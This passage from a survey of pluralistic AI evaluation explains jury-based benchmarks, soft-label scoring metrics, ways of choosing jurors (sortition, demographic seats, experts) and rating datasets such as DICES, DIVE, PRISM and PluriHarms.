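A benchmark can also fail to be jury-pluralistic if it keeps everyone's ratings but doesn't define how to turn them into a score for a response. *PluriHarms* collected 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are, deliberately including prompts that divide people. It is useful for studying where and why people disagree, but the raters judged only prompts, so there are no responses for a juror function to score. OpenAI's CoVal dataset is closer to a jury because about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked several responses to each prompt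 and proposed criteria for a good one. OpenAI presents CoVal as a tool for understanding disagreement and says it isn't meant to describe a single correct answer. Two developers could therefore combine the same rankings by different rules and get different winners.

A harder case is a company that publishes every juror's scores and its welfare function, but not who the jurors are or how it picked them. This satisfies the formula, because w takes only numbers as input. But Sorensen and colleagues want juries so that people can reason about whom a model serves, and outsiders can't do that here. In an illustrative scenario from Gordon and colleagues, a woman called Saanvi proposes a jury for her online community and lets other members try alternatives. They discover they want more women on the jury for articles about women's issues, and more Black women when an article is about a Black woman.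 They could not have had that discussion if the jury were anonymous. Openness about the jury is therefore worth adding as a separate condition.

The formula also works when the jurors aren't people. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) takes the median of five juror functions, with a language model as each juror.

### Other pluralistic benchmarks and models

Sorensen and colleagues define two more types of pluralistic benchmark. A multi-objective benchmark scores a model on several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and reports each score separately. One model is a "Pareto improvement" on another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A model ranks at the top of the leaderboard if no other model is a Pareto improvement on it. If one model scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and another scores 6 and 7, both rank at the top. A third model that scores 6 and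 5 does not, because both of the others are Pareto improvements on it.

A jury is a special case of multi-objective evaluation, with each person's satisfaction as a separate objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this explicit by giving every affected person their own objective. A jury benchmark has to combine the separate scores, whereas a multi-objective benchmark can just report them. Separate scores alone would be little use with a large jury. Neither wedding joke is a Pareto improvement on the other, and as the jury grows, it becomes less likely that any response will suit every juror at least as well as its rivals do.

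A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can move between goals on request. The evaluator steers the model towards each of several trade-offs, such as mostly helpful or mostly cautious, scores its responses by that trade-off, and adds up the results. A model that gives excellent cautious answers but can't become more forthcoming loses points. The evaluator doesn't need a jury, since a trade-off is just a weighting of goals.

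The same 2024 paper describes three kinds of pluralistic model. The two lists don't match one to one, because the models are grouped by behaviour and the benchmarks by scoring method. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three kinds of model with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

| Kind of model | What it does with the question | What an evaluator checks |
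|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access | Whether the reply covers the views people hold |
| Steerable | Answers from a requested viewpoint, such as putting people with limited mobility first | Whether the reply is faithful to that viewpoint |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population does, say 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Whether the frequencies match |

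The first name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.

A jury might like or dislike any of these. Some jurors will want an overview of the arguments about car-free streets and others will want a recommendation, so a jury's score doesn't measure how well a reply covers the range of viewpoints. Jury scoring conflicts most with the goal of distributional models. A model that always gives the reply with the highest welfare score gets the best possible result on a jury benchmark, but it gives the same reply every time, which is usually a poor match to a divided population.

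Sorensen and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions and suit human preferences tends to make their survey answers less like people's. For one version of Llama 2, the distance between the model's answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.37 before such training to 0.53 after it, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. This makes the model less suitable for simulating surveys, but it isn't evidence about how a jury would rate its replies.

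Researchers have tested matching a distribution and steering much more often than covering the reasonable views. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that tested at least one of these three behaviours against a defined human population. Their count has 18 entries for matching a distribution, 16 for steering and 4 for covering the reasonable views, with a paper counted more than once if it tested several behaviours or types of population. Wu and Bodhwani treat raising people's welfare as a separate goal, and recommend that anyone who pursues it also report how it affects coverage and frequencies.

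### Scoring a predicted split

Soft-label scoring compares a system's predicted split of ratings with the raters' actual split. It is the method most easily mistaken for jury scoring, because both start from many people's ratings and neither reduces them to a majority vote. The best-known soft-label competition is Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another.

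Earlier editions measured the distance with cross-entropy. If p is the real share for an option and q is the predicted share, cross-entropy is the sum of −p ln q over all the options, and lower is better. Take a reply that 60% of raters call harmful and 40% call harmless. For a system that predicts 90% and 10%, the cross-entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.98

A system that predicts the true 60% and 40% gets 0.67. The better prediction gets the better score, but even a perfect one scores above zero unless the raters were unanimous. If everybody calls a reply harmful, a system that predicts 80% and 20% is wrong, yet it scores −ln 0.8, or 0.22, which looks much better than the 0.67 for a perfect prediction on the divided reply. An average cross-entropy therefore mixes the system's mistakes with the raters' disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it in 2025, citing earlier work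 that found it had several counterintuitive properties.

One replacement is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the real and predicted shares. For the 90% prediction it is

|0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.6

A perfect prediction always scores 0, and the worst possible prediction scores 2. The score works well for yes-or-no questions, but on a rating scale it ignores how far apart the ratings are.

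A sarcasm item from LeWiDi shows the problem. You walk into a room, Steve says "hi", and you reply "hi". Four raters scored the sarcasm of the reply from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose two systems correctly predict that half the raters chose 1 and a quarter chose 2, but one predicts that the remaining quarter chose 4 and the other predicts 6. The Manhattan distance from the actual ratings is 0.5 for both systems, although 4 is much closer than 6 to the actual rating of 3.

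The Wasserstein distance corrects this. It is the smallest total movement that turns the predicted shares into the real ones, counting each movement as the size of the share times the number of points it moves. For the first system, a quarter of the raters must move by one point, which gives a distance of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. For the second, they must move by three points, which gives 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The largest possible distance depends on the length of the scale, so Leonardelli and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across datasets.

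All three measures can miss errors about groups, because the soft label doesn't record which group gave which answers. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a question. In the first group 80% choose option A, and in the second 20% do. A model predicts the reverse, 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right, so the distance is zero, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

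LeWiDi-2025 had a second task that addresses this, in which systems predict each rater's answer and the evaluator scores the errors person by person. Predicting individual answers is also a good way to produce soft labels. The system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) won both tasks by predicting each rater's response first and then combining the predictions into shares. The next two teams in the soft-label ranking used the same approach.

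Even the second task has no welfare function. It tests how accurately a system forecasts people's ratings of a text that somebody else wrote, whereas a jury benchmark tests whether jurors think the system's own response is good. A chatbot could forecast every juror's reaction correctly and still give a reply that most of them dislike.

### From a predicted split to a response

In the wedding joke example, six of the ten jurors prefer A and four prefer B. A system that predicts exactly that split has a Manhattan distance of zero, but its prediction doesn't determine which joke the chatbot should tell.

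Joke A wins a majority vote, the two jokes tie on mean score, and B wins if they are ranked by their lowest score. The chatbot could also copy the split and tell joke A 60% of the time, as a distributional model would. Jurors 7–10 would then give an average score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.2, which is worse for them than always hearing B and lower than the 3 that B gets from its least satisfied jurors. The forecast is compatible with all of these policies, so the evaluator has to choose between them on other grounds.

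The 60 to 40 split also leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose jurors 7–10 had given A a 3 instead of a 1. They would still prefer B, so the split would be the same, but A's mean would rise to 4.2, clearly above B's, and its lowest score would rise to 3, level with B's. A juror function therefore has to return a number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of work on combining preferences, reports a related limit that has been proved in two simplified models of how people choose. If each person makes only one comparison between two responses, the answers can't determine which response a more egalitarian rule should prefer.

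If a system predicted the spread of scores for each joke separately (60% fives and 40% ones for A), an evaluator could calculate the mean and the lowest score. So soft labels are enough for a jury-style score, provided that every juror counts equally and the evaluator takes one request at a time. To give some jurors more weight, or to find out whether the same people give the low scores on every request, the evaluator needs individual ratings. Either way, someone still has to choose the rule for combining scores. Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it.

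### How close existing benchmarks come

Many datasets now keep individual ratings, but few come with a stated welfare function. None of the 2026 projects described here meets the whole definition with human jurors rating a shared set of responses.

An earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), came close to being a jury-pluralistic benchmark. It had 1,500 people talk to language models and rate the replies, with samples meant to represent the US and the UK. The paper gives two measures of welfare: a model's average rating, and the average likelihood that people rate it highest in the opening turn of a conversation.

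Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens if a small group chooses one model for everybody. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers calculated how well that model suited various parts of the population. In the US, groups of 100 white people tended to pick models that gave the whole population higher average welfare than those picked by representative groups of 100, but non-white people did worse. Judged only by the overall average, the all-white groups would have looked better. No model satisfied everyone, and even the most popular one in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown.

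PRISM has a known jury, individual scores and stated rules, but it lacks a common test. Participants chose their own topics, and the average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, so different jurors mostly scored different replies. Some of their disagreement could come from having had different conversations.

HUMAINE is the strongest candidate from 2026. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. They weighted the results to match census data, then scored each model by its expected total from one match against each of the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The jury and the averaging rule are public, and the leaderboard is ongoing and adds new models.

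But HUMAINE doesn't measure individual jurors. Its statistical model estimates one overall strength for each language model and adjusts it for a participant's age group, ethnicity and politics, so it treats two people who match on all three as interchangeable. The results still show how rankings differ between groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, and in the UK it dropped from second to tenth. These figures don't show whether the same minority within an age group always loses out.

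Haghtalab and colleagues repair the pooled leaderboard differently, by requiring a ranking in which, for any cutoff k, no more than 1/k of users prefer some excluded model to everything in the top k. In their divided population, 40% of people prefer f to all of a, b and c. That is more than a third, so a ranking with a, b and c on top fails at k = 3, and moving f into the top three fixes it. Their method achieves an approximate version of this property with a limited number of comparisons per user. This fairness condition protects large minorities, but it applies to a list of models and doesn't produce a welfare score for a response. A minority of 5% also gets no protection until the list is at least 20 models long.

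Two other projects have parts that HUMAINE lacks, but each is missing something else. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) has an explicit rule that scores each statement by how well it fits the participant it fits worst. However, a language model estimates this fit from each participant's opinion, so the jurors are simulations of people who never rated the statement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses real preferences between responses to calculate each person's welfare, including that of the best and worst off. It was designed to analyse training methods, and it doesn't offer a test that a developer could run on a new model.

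*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared small Llama models trained on preferences from differently selected groups of raters. The model trained on a demographically representative panel ranked first under all six aggregation methods. Trying several methods is a useful check for any jury benchmark, because a result is more convincing when it doesn't depend on the method chosen. *GrandJury* (2025) is a protocol for building such benchmarks, with traceable judgments from several raters and a stated rule for gradually giving older judgments less weight. It comes with software and a public collection of model outputs, but developers still have to recruit a jury and justify its membership.

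## Choosing who sits on the jury

Replacing a single juror can decide which response wins. The two wedding jokes in the previous section tied with a mean score of 3.4. If one of the six jurors who preferred the sharp joke were replaced by someone who scored like the other four, the gentle joke would win 3.5 to 3.0.

Sorensen and colleagues leave open whom a jury should represent. It could represent a country, another population or a field of expertise, or its makers could deliberately amplify certain perspectives. Developers have rarely made this choice openly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that they had mostly recruited raters through crowd-work sites and contractors, and calls for more thought about whom they ask.

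### Possible juries

The most obvious jury is a representative sample of a population. If a chatbot affects everybody, nobody has a special claim to judge it, and a sample treats people as equals. But an accurate sample gives small groups very few seats. If 4.5% of a country's people are LGBTQ, a random jury of 12 has a 58% chance of including no LGBTQ people. A jury of 1,000 would include about 45, but the other 955 would easily outweigh them in an average.

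A company could instead draw the jury from its users, who know what they want from the service and are affected by the results. This jury leaves out people who are affected without being users, such as someone whose ex-partner asks a chatbot to help write threatening messages. It also leaves out people who disliked the service and quit, so the remaining users may approve of the replies that drove the others away.

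A third option is to give extra seats to the people most affected. Members of a group that attracts a lot of abuse may recognise insults that outsiders miss, or know that a phrase outsiders find offensive is harmless. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three pools of US raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 online comments, many of which mentioned one of the two groups.

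On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The LGBTQ pool's figure was almost the same. Of the comments with these large differences, 71% mentioned identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages matched exactly. Two groups of five people will differ on some comments by chance, so identity can't account for the whole 12%.

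The differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. The odds of a "toxic" rating were only about 4% lower in the control pool than in the LGBTQ pool, and the control and African American pools did not differ significantly. The control pool was less likely than the African American pool to see threats but slightly more likely to see insults. So giving more seats to a targeted group changes some verdicts without simply making the jury stricter. The study may also understate disagreement, because applicants had to match set answers on at least 75% of the screening questions, which could have excluded people with unusual views.

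The main objection to this kind of jury is that people disagree about who is most affected. A filter that removes a post affects the person who wrote it as well as the people the post might have hurt.

Experts are an attractive choice when a good answer depends on knowledge, as in medicine, and the public may trust them more. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users decisions about posts and randomly varied who had supposedly made them. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of fellow users, although earlier research had suggested that juries would do best.

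However, experts may apply a standard that other people don't share. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared three experts with five crowd workers who had scored the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The two panels' average scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07 on four measures of quality. Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowd workers weren't answering at random. But only the experts' scores depended on which of 16 computer systems had written the summary, so a benchmark for comparing those systems would have worked with the expert jury but not the crowd jury.

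That doesn't prove the experts were right, and expertise may not be the only cause of the gap. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. Experts can also disagree with one another, as the three psychiatrists did in the study by Jafari and colleagues. A small expert jury may therefore mostly reflect which professionals the makers happened to hire.

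Finally, the jury can change with the subject. Gordon and colleagues compare this to academic peer review, where editors pick different reviewers for each paper. In one of their examples, six of the 12 jurors stay the same. The other six are women if a post contains "#metoo" and Black people if it contains "#blm". In their scenario about Saanvi's online community, members agree to reserve four seats for whichever group the article's news category concerns.

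This avoids having one fixed jury for everything, but the choice of jurors now depends heavily on the rule that identifies the subject. A keyword rule would miss a post that attacks women without using the hashtag, and someone has to decide how to choose jurors for a post that concerns two groups. Changing the jury by subject also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. If a model averages 3.8 on questions about religion and 3.2 on questions about politics, the politics jury may just have been harsher. Comparing two models on the same questions is still fair, because the same jurors score both.

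### What moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all from Discord or Reddit, to design a jury for an imaginary social media platform. Each moderator looked at sample comments and then filled 12 seats by specifying jurors' gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries because two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

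The dataset's "implicit jury", the average makeup of the people who had rated each comment, was 74% White. Non-White jurors held about three quarters of the seats on the moderators' juries, 2.9 times their share of the implicit jury.

The moderators' juries also had 31.5 times the dataset's share of non-binary jurors. The ratio is this large mostly because the dataset has so few non-binary raters. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found 23 non-binary people among 5,002 raters sampled from the same dataset, or about 0.5%. If that share is typical of the dataset, the moderators gave non-binary people fewer than two of the 12 seats on average.

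Thirteen of the 16 moderators explained their choices in terms of diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may also have influenced them. It listed seven options for race, so anyone who spread the seats evenly across them would have given 86% to non-White jurors.

The researchers then used their system to predict each jury's verdicts and compared these with those of a standard classifier trained on merged labels. On average, 13.6% of comments switched between toxic and non-toxic. The comments that switched tended to be more divisive, with two raters disagreeing 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

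The study had only 18 moderators, all under 35 and most of them White, so other people might choose quite different juries. The 14% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of jury membership, because the researchers changed the prediction method as well as the jury. Their system predicts the original raters' ratings more accurately than the standard classifier does, so some verdicts would probably have switched even if every moderator had kept the implicit jury.

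### How close a verdict is to changing

Keeping the predictions fixed and changing only the jurors is a cleaner way to study membership. Gordon and colleagues do this by searching for a "counterfactual jury", the jury that would reverse a verdict with the smallest change in membership.

Suppose a jury has 12 seats, jurors score toxicity from 0 to 4, and a mean above 1 makes a comment toxic. Group A's predicted score for a comment is 0.6 and group B's is 1.6. If A has eight seats and B has four, the mean is

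(8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.6) / 12 ≈ 0.93

so the comment is not toxic. Moving one seat from A to B gives

(7 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.6) / 12 ≈ 1.02

and the comment becomes toxic. One seat decides the verdict.

With many groups, a computer has to do the search. Let p<sub>k</sub> be the number of seats group k has now, q<sub>k</sub> its number on the altered jury, and s<sub>k</sub> its predicted score. To turn a non-toxic verdict into a toxic one, the program looks for whole numbers q<sub>k</sub> that make

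Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)²

as small as possible, while the seats still add up to 12 and the new mean, Σ q<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub> / 12, is above 1. Moving one seat from A to B costs 1² + 1² = 2, and moving two costs 2² + 2² = 8. Because the changes are squared, the search prefers to take one seat from each of two groups rather than two seats from the same group.

Sometimes no division of the seats can bring the mean above 1. If group A scored the comment 0.6 and group B scored it 0.9, the mean would stay below 1 however the seats were divided, so there would be no point in arguing over how many each group should get. A benchmark's makers could use the same search over seat divisions to report how many of their verdicts depend on a single seat.

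The calculation treats each group as if it had one score, but individuals vary. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of a 12-person jury would typically vary by about 0.29 depending on which individuals were drawn, whereas moving a seat from A to B changes it by only 0.08. Two juries with the same eight-to-four split would often reach opposite verdicts. Gordon and colleagues deal with this by drawing 100 juries with the chosen makeup, taking the median result, and showing how many juries reached each verdict. This is easy with predicted jurors. With real people, the makers would instead need a much larger jury, of 144 people, to bring the random variation down to 0.08.

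### The dispute over demographic seats

The moderators could choose jurors by demographic traits alone, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Ordinary datasets underrepresent some groups, and models trained on them can work badly for those groups. In Gordon and colleagues' tests, the standard classifier's predictions missed Black raters' scores by 1.12 points on average, compared with 0.87 for White raters. Traits are also easy to ask about, and outsiders can check the jury's demographic makeup.

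The objection is that a group's average is weak evidence about any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. White raters may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but that isn't enough to predict how a particular White juror will rate a particular sentence.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much demographic traits help predict a person's ratings. They started with a model that had a separate component for each of their 5,002 raters, trained on that person's own ratings. Then they added components shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. Adding the real groups didn't significantly improve predictions over either the original model or the random groups.

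Traits may still be useful despite this result. The model already had ratings from every person, so it may have picked up any effect of their background from those. The experiment also used one trait at a time, so it couldn't detect effects that only appear when traits combine.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by training a language model on five datasets, covering offensiveness, politeness and other subjective questions, and giving it each rater's age, gender, race and education together. These details improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but an arbitrary ID number for each person worked much better. For people the model hadn't seen before, the details made almost no difference.

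The model improved because it was using the traits to recognise individuals. It improved most for raters whose combination of traits was unique, and so worked like an ID number, and showed no consistent gain for raters with common combinations. Someone who reserves a jury seat for a Hispanic woman in her forties with a college degree therefore learns very little about how she will vote. All the raters were in the US, though, and differences between countries could be larger.

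Raters' traits can still help predict average ratings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied three datasets in which no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people rating the same item. Giving language models the raters' traits did little or nothing to improve predictions of individual ratings, but more clearly improved predictions of the average for a group or for all raters. Personal quirks mostly cancel out in an average, while consistent differences between groups remain. Xu and Jurgens report that background influences ratings mainly on socially charged questions, and doesn't consistently explain them on tasks such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

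These results are a problem for small juries, because three jurors are far too few to show what a group thinks on average. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by 0.2 points, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The mean score of three jurors from one group would typically be off by 0.58 points, nearly three times the difference between the groups. With 100 jurors from each group, the typical error in each mean would fall to 0.1.

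Supporters of demographic seats can reply that people can have a fair claim to take part in decisions that affect them, even if nobody can predict their opinions from their race or age. If an all-White jury gave the same average scores as a mixed one, Black users could still object that they had no say. Gordon and colleagues make a related argument when they describe their approach as procedural justice, which concerns whether a decision was made in the right way and doesn't guarantee a fair result.

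This is a better justification for demographic seats than the claim that they capture a group's opinion, but it only works if real people fill the seats. A model that predicts how "a Black woman" would vote doesn't give any Black woman a say, and the evidence suggests that its predictions would be poor. This justification also means that a benchmark shouldn't present the scores of two or three jurors as the view of their whole group.

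Makers could instead allocate seats by attitudes, such as how serious people think online abuse is, since Fleisig and colleagues' review found that attitudes are better predictors of ratings. Gordon and colleagues also suggest finding groups from patterns in the ratings themselves. Either method could capture a wider range of opinion with fewer jurors. But it would be hard to tell members of a minority that they don't need a seat because someone else tends to vote the way they do.

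### Random selection with quotas

If jury seats are meant to give people a fair say, the jury's makers still have to choose individuals to fill them. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy question, have worked on this problem for years. Their method is called sortition, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applies it to preference data for language models.

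*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers usually choose an assembly's members. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and some volunteer. Because some groups volunteer more than others, the organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and then draw a panel of volunteers that meets them.

Quotas make the panel more representative but give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, but only half the population are. A panel of ten needs five graduates and five non-graduates, so each graduate has a 5 in 80 chance, about 6%, and each non-graduate has a 5 in 20 chance, or 25%. No method can equalise these chances without breaking the quotas.

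Some selection methods make volunteers' chances of being picked much more unequal than they have to be. Older algorithms filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. This left some volunteers with almost no chance. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, instead assigns probabilities to complete panels that meet the quotas, then draws one of them. It sets the probabilities so that the least likely volunteer's chance is as high as possible, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. It starts with a few panels and keeps adding the one that would improve fairness the most, so it doesn't have to list every possible panel.

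The LEXIMIN algorithm was tested on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so with equal chances each would have had a 6.4% chance of selection. Under an older, widely used algorithm, the least likely volunteer had at most a 0.03% chance. LEXIMIN raised this to 2.6%. In a jury benchmark, using LEXIMIN would mean that people with unusual combinations of traits were no longer almost certain to be left out.

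Quotas balance a jury only on the traits they cover. People who volunteer to rate chatbots may be more enthusiastic about technology than others of the same age and education, and quotas for age or education would not correct that.

Separate quotas can also miss combinations of traits, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. A jury of five older women and five young men could meet quotas for women and for people under 35 without including any young women. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible, because six traits with three categories each produce 729 combinations, far more than most juries have seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) mentions a compromise in which organisers set joint quotas for a few traits, such as gender and race, and a separate quota for another, such as income.

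### Who has the authority to choose

Even with random selection, someone has to pick the population and write the quotas. Gordon and colleagues give that responsibility to the people building the system. This is practical, but it creates a conflict of interest when a company scores its own model, since the company could try different juries until it found one that rated the model highly. Fixing the jury before anyone sees the scores would prevent the most obvious abuse.

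Companies also control what happens after they ask the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI selected and surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, then compared their views with its own written rules. It reported that people largely agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided what to change, and it revised some of the rules.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* describes ways to give the affected people more control. They could elect representatives under a proportional voting system, or each could delegate their vote to someone they trust, who could delegate it again. With either method, the developer would no longer choose individual jurors, but someone would still have to decide who counts as affected and can vote.

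As a safeguard, Gordon and colleagues want organisations to tell the people affected who is on the jury, and to publish an interactive tool that lets anyone see how a different jury would decide. They compare the debate this would allow to a Batson challenge in US courts, in which one side argues that the other has removed a juror for an impermissible reason, such as race.

People who dislike a decision may not see it as legitimate, even if the process was fair and open. Pan and colleagues found that in the Facebook experiment, people's views of a decision's legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position and then blame the jurors for unpopular decisions. They argue that the organisation that deploys the system should remain accountable for it.

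## Datasets that keep each person's ratings

Once a benchmark's makers have chosen a jury, they need its ratings. Several public datasets keep every rater's answers, but they differ in which raters judged which items, and those assignments limit what anyone can later calculate.

### Everyone rates everything, or each person rates a few items

In a crossed design, every rater judges every item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used this design in *DICES Dataset* for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, who lived in the US, judged the safety of the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. Because no ratings are missing, anyone can compare two raters on the same 350 replies or check whether the same people are always in the minority.

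Crossed designs take a lot of each person's time. At the median pace of about two minutes per conversation, rating all 350 would take almost 12 hours. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters from their analysis for signs of poor work, such as rating very fast or giving every conversation the same label. This removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. Some of the 19 may not have been careless, since a person who sincerely considered every reply safe would also have given every conversation the same label. The released data include all 19, so users can decide whether to exclude them.

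The alternative is to give each person a small share of the items. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pairs, each made up of an AI-generated image and the request that produced it. The researchers asked 637 people to rate about 50 pairs each. They recruited equal numbers from 30 groups, defined by combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and divided the pairs among the members of each group, so most pairs have a rating from someone in most of the 30 groups.

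This works well for comparing broad groups but badly for comparing individuals. Two people from different groups share an average of only 2.5 pairs (50 × 50 / 1,000), which is too few to tell whether they usually disagree.

PRISM has even less overlap, because people rated replies in their own conversations. Benchmark makers could fix this by showing one person's conversation to the whole jury, if outsiders judge replies much as the original participant did. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) tested this on a sample of PRISM replies. On average, outsiders who read the replies gave ratings only 0.41 points away from the original ones, while those who listened gave ratings 7.29 points higher. So changing the audience seems to have little effect on the average rating of written replies, but matching averages don't prove that any particular outsider would agree with the original participant.

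### Requests or responses

Raters can judge what a user asks or what the model answers. *PluriHarms*, the January 2026 dataset of 150 requests, has people rate requests because those ratings don't depend on any particular model, each person can rate more items, and companies usually apply their safety filters to requests.

A jury benchmark has to score responses, and ratings of the requests are a poor substitute for ratings of the responses. A juror might consider a question about self-harm methods very dangerous and still approve of a reply that declines to list them and offers support.

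Ratings of responses have their own weakness because people can only choose from what they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, people's choices can't show who would have preferred a religious one.

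Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. They looked at two dimensions on which people's values differ around the world: from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. They gave everyday requests to 21 language models and sampled each model's replies in sets of four. On average, only 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned towards survival values. When they asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. A language model classified the replies, and it matched the researchers' own labels on 80% to 91% of those they had checked. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the improvement is too large for labelling errors to explain.

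Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend that a dataset's documentation state which responses were available to raters, who the raters were, which of their traits the makers kept, what the makers averaged over, and how they recorded disagreement.

### Random or contested items

A random sample of real requests would show how often people disagree in practice, but it might include few contested items, and each rating costs money. Most makers of these datasets therefore look for items that people are likely to disagree about. PRISM asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. The unguided conversations tended to be about topics such as recipes and travel, while the controversial ones were more often about abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict.

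For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues started with more than 5,000 request-image pairs from a public challenge to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Each pair already had six votes, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained in safety policy. Within each topic, the researchers took the evenly split pairs first. All six votes were "unsafe" for 44% of the original pairs, compared with 5.5% of those in DIVE.

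Selecting pairs this way finds disagreement efficiently, but it makes some comparisons unfair. Rastogi and colleagues report that the trained raters missed many images that DIVE's more diverse raters considered harmful, especially biased ones. Some of that gap exists because the selection had removed most of the pairs that the trained raters agreed were unsafe. In 366 of the 1,000 remaining pairs, all five trained raters had voted "safe".

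PluriHarms avoided this problem by choosing requests before anyone rated them. But people disagree more about requests chosen to be contentious than about ordinary ones, so neither dataset can be used to estimate how often readers disagree about a typical chatbot reply.

### What to record about raters

Nearly every dataset of this kind records age and gender, and most record ethnicity. PRISM also includes participants' descriptions of their values and their instructions for how an AI model should behave.

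Datasets often omit raters' country. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that included both raters' demographic traits and their country or nationality, and found eight. They sorted countries into cultural zones, using a map based on the World Values Survey, and found that a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after allowing for age, gender and ethnicity. They estimate that about 10% of the items would probably pass as safe if the raters didn't include enough people from a culture that considers them unsafe.

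The way researchers recruit raters can create differences in ratings that look cultural. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues found that safety judgments differed significantly between regions and also between the platforms that supplied the raters. If a benchmark's Indian raters come from one company and its American raters from another, researchers can't separate the effect of region from the effect of platform.

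### How the makers of PluriHarms found borderline requests

PluriHarms has a fully crossed design, in which the same 100 people each rated all 150 requests. Its makers first produced far more requests than they needed, then selected suitable ones.

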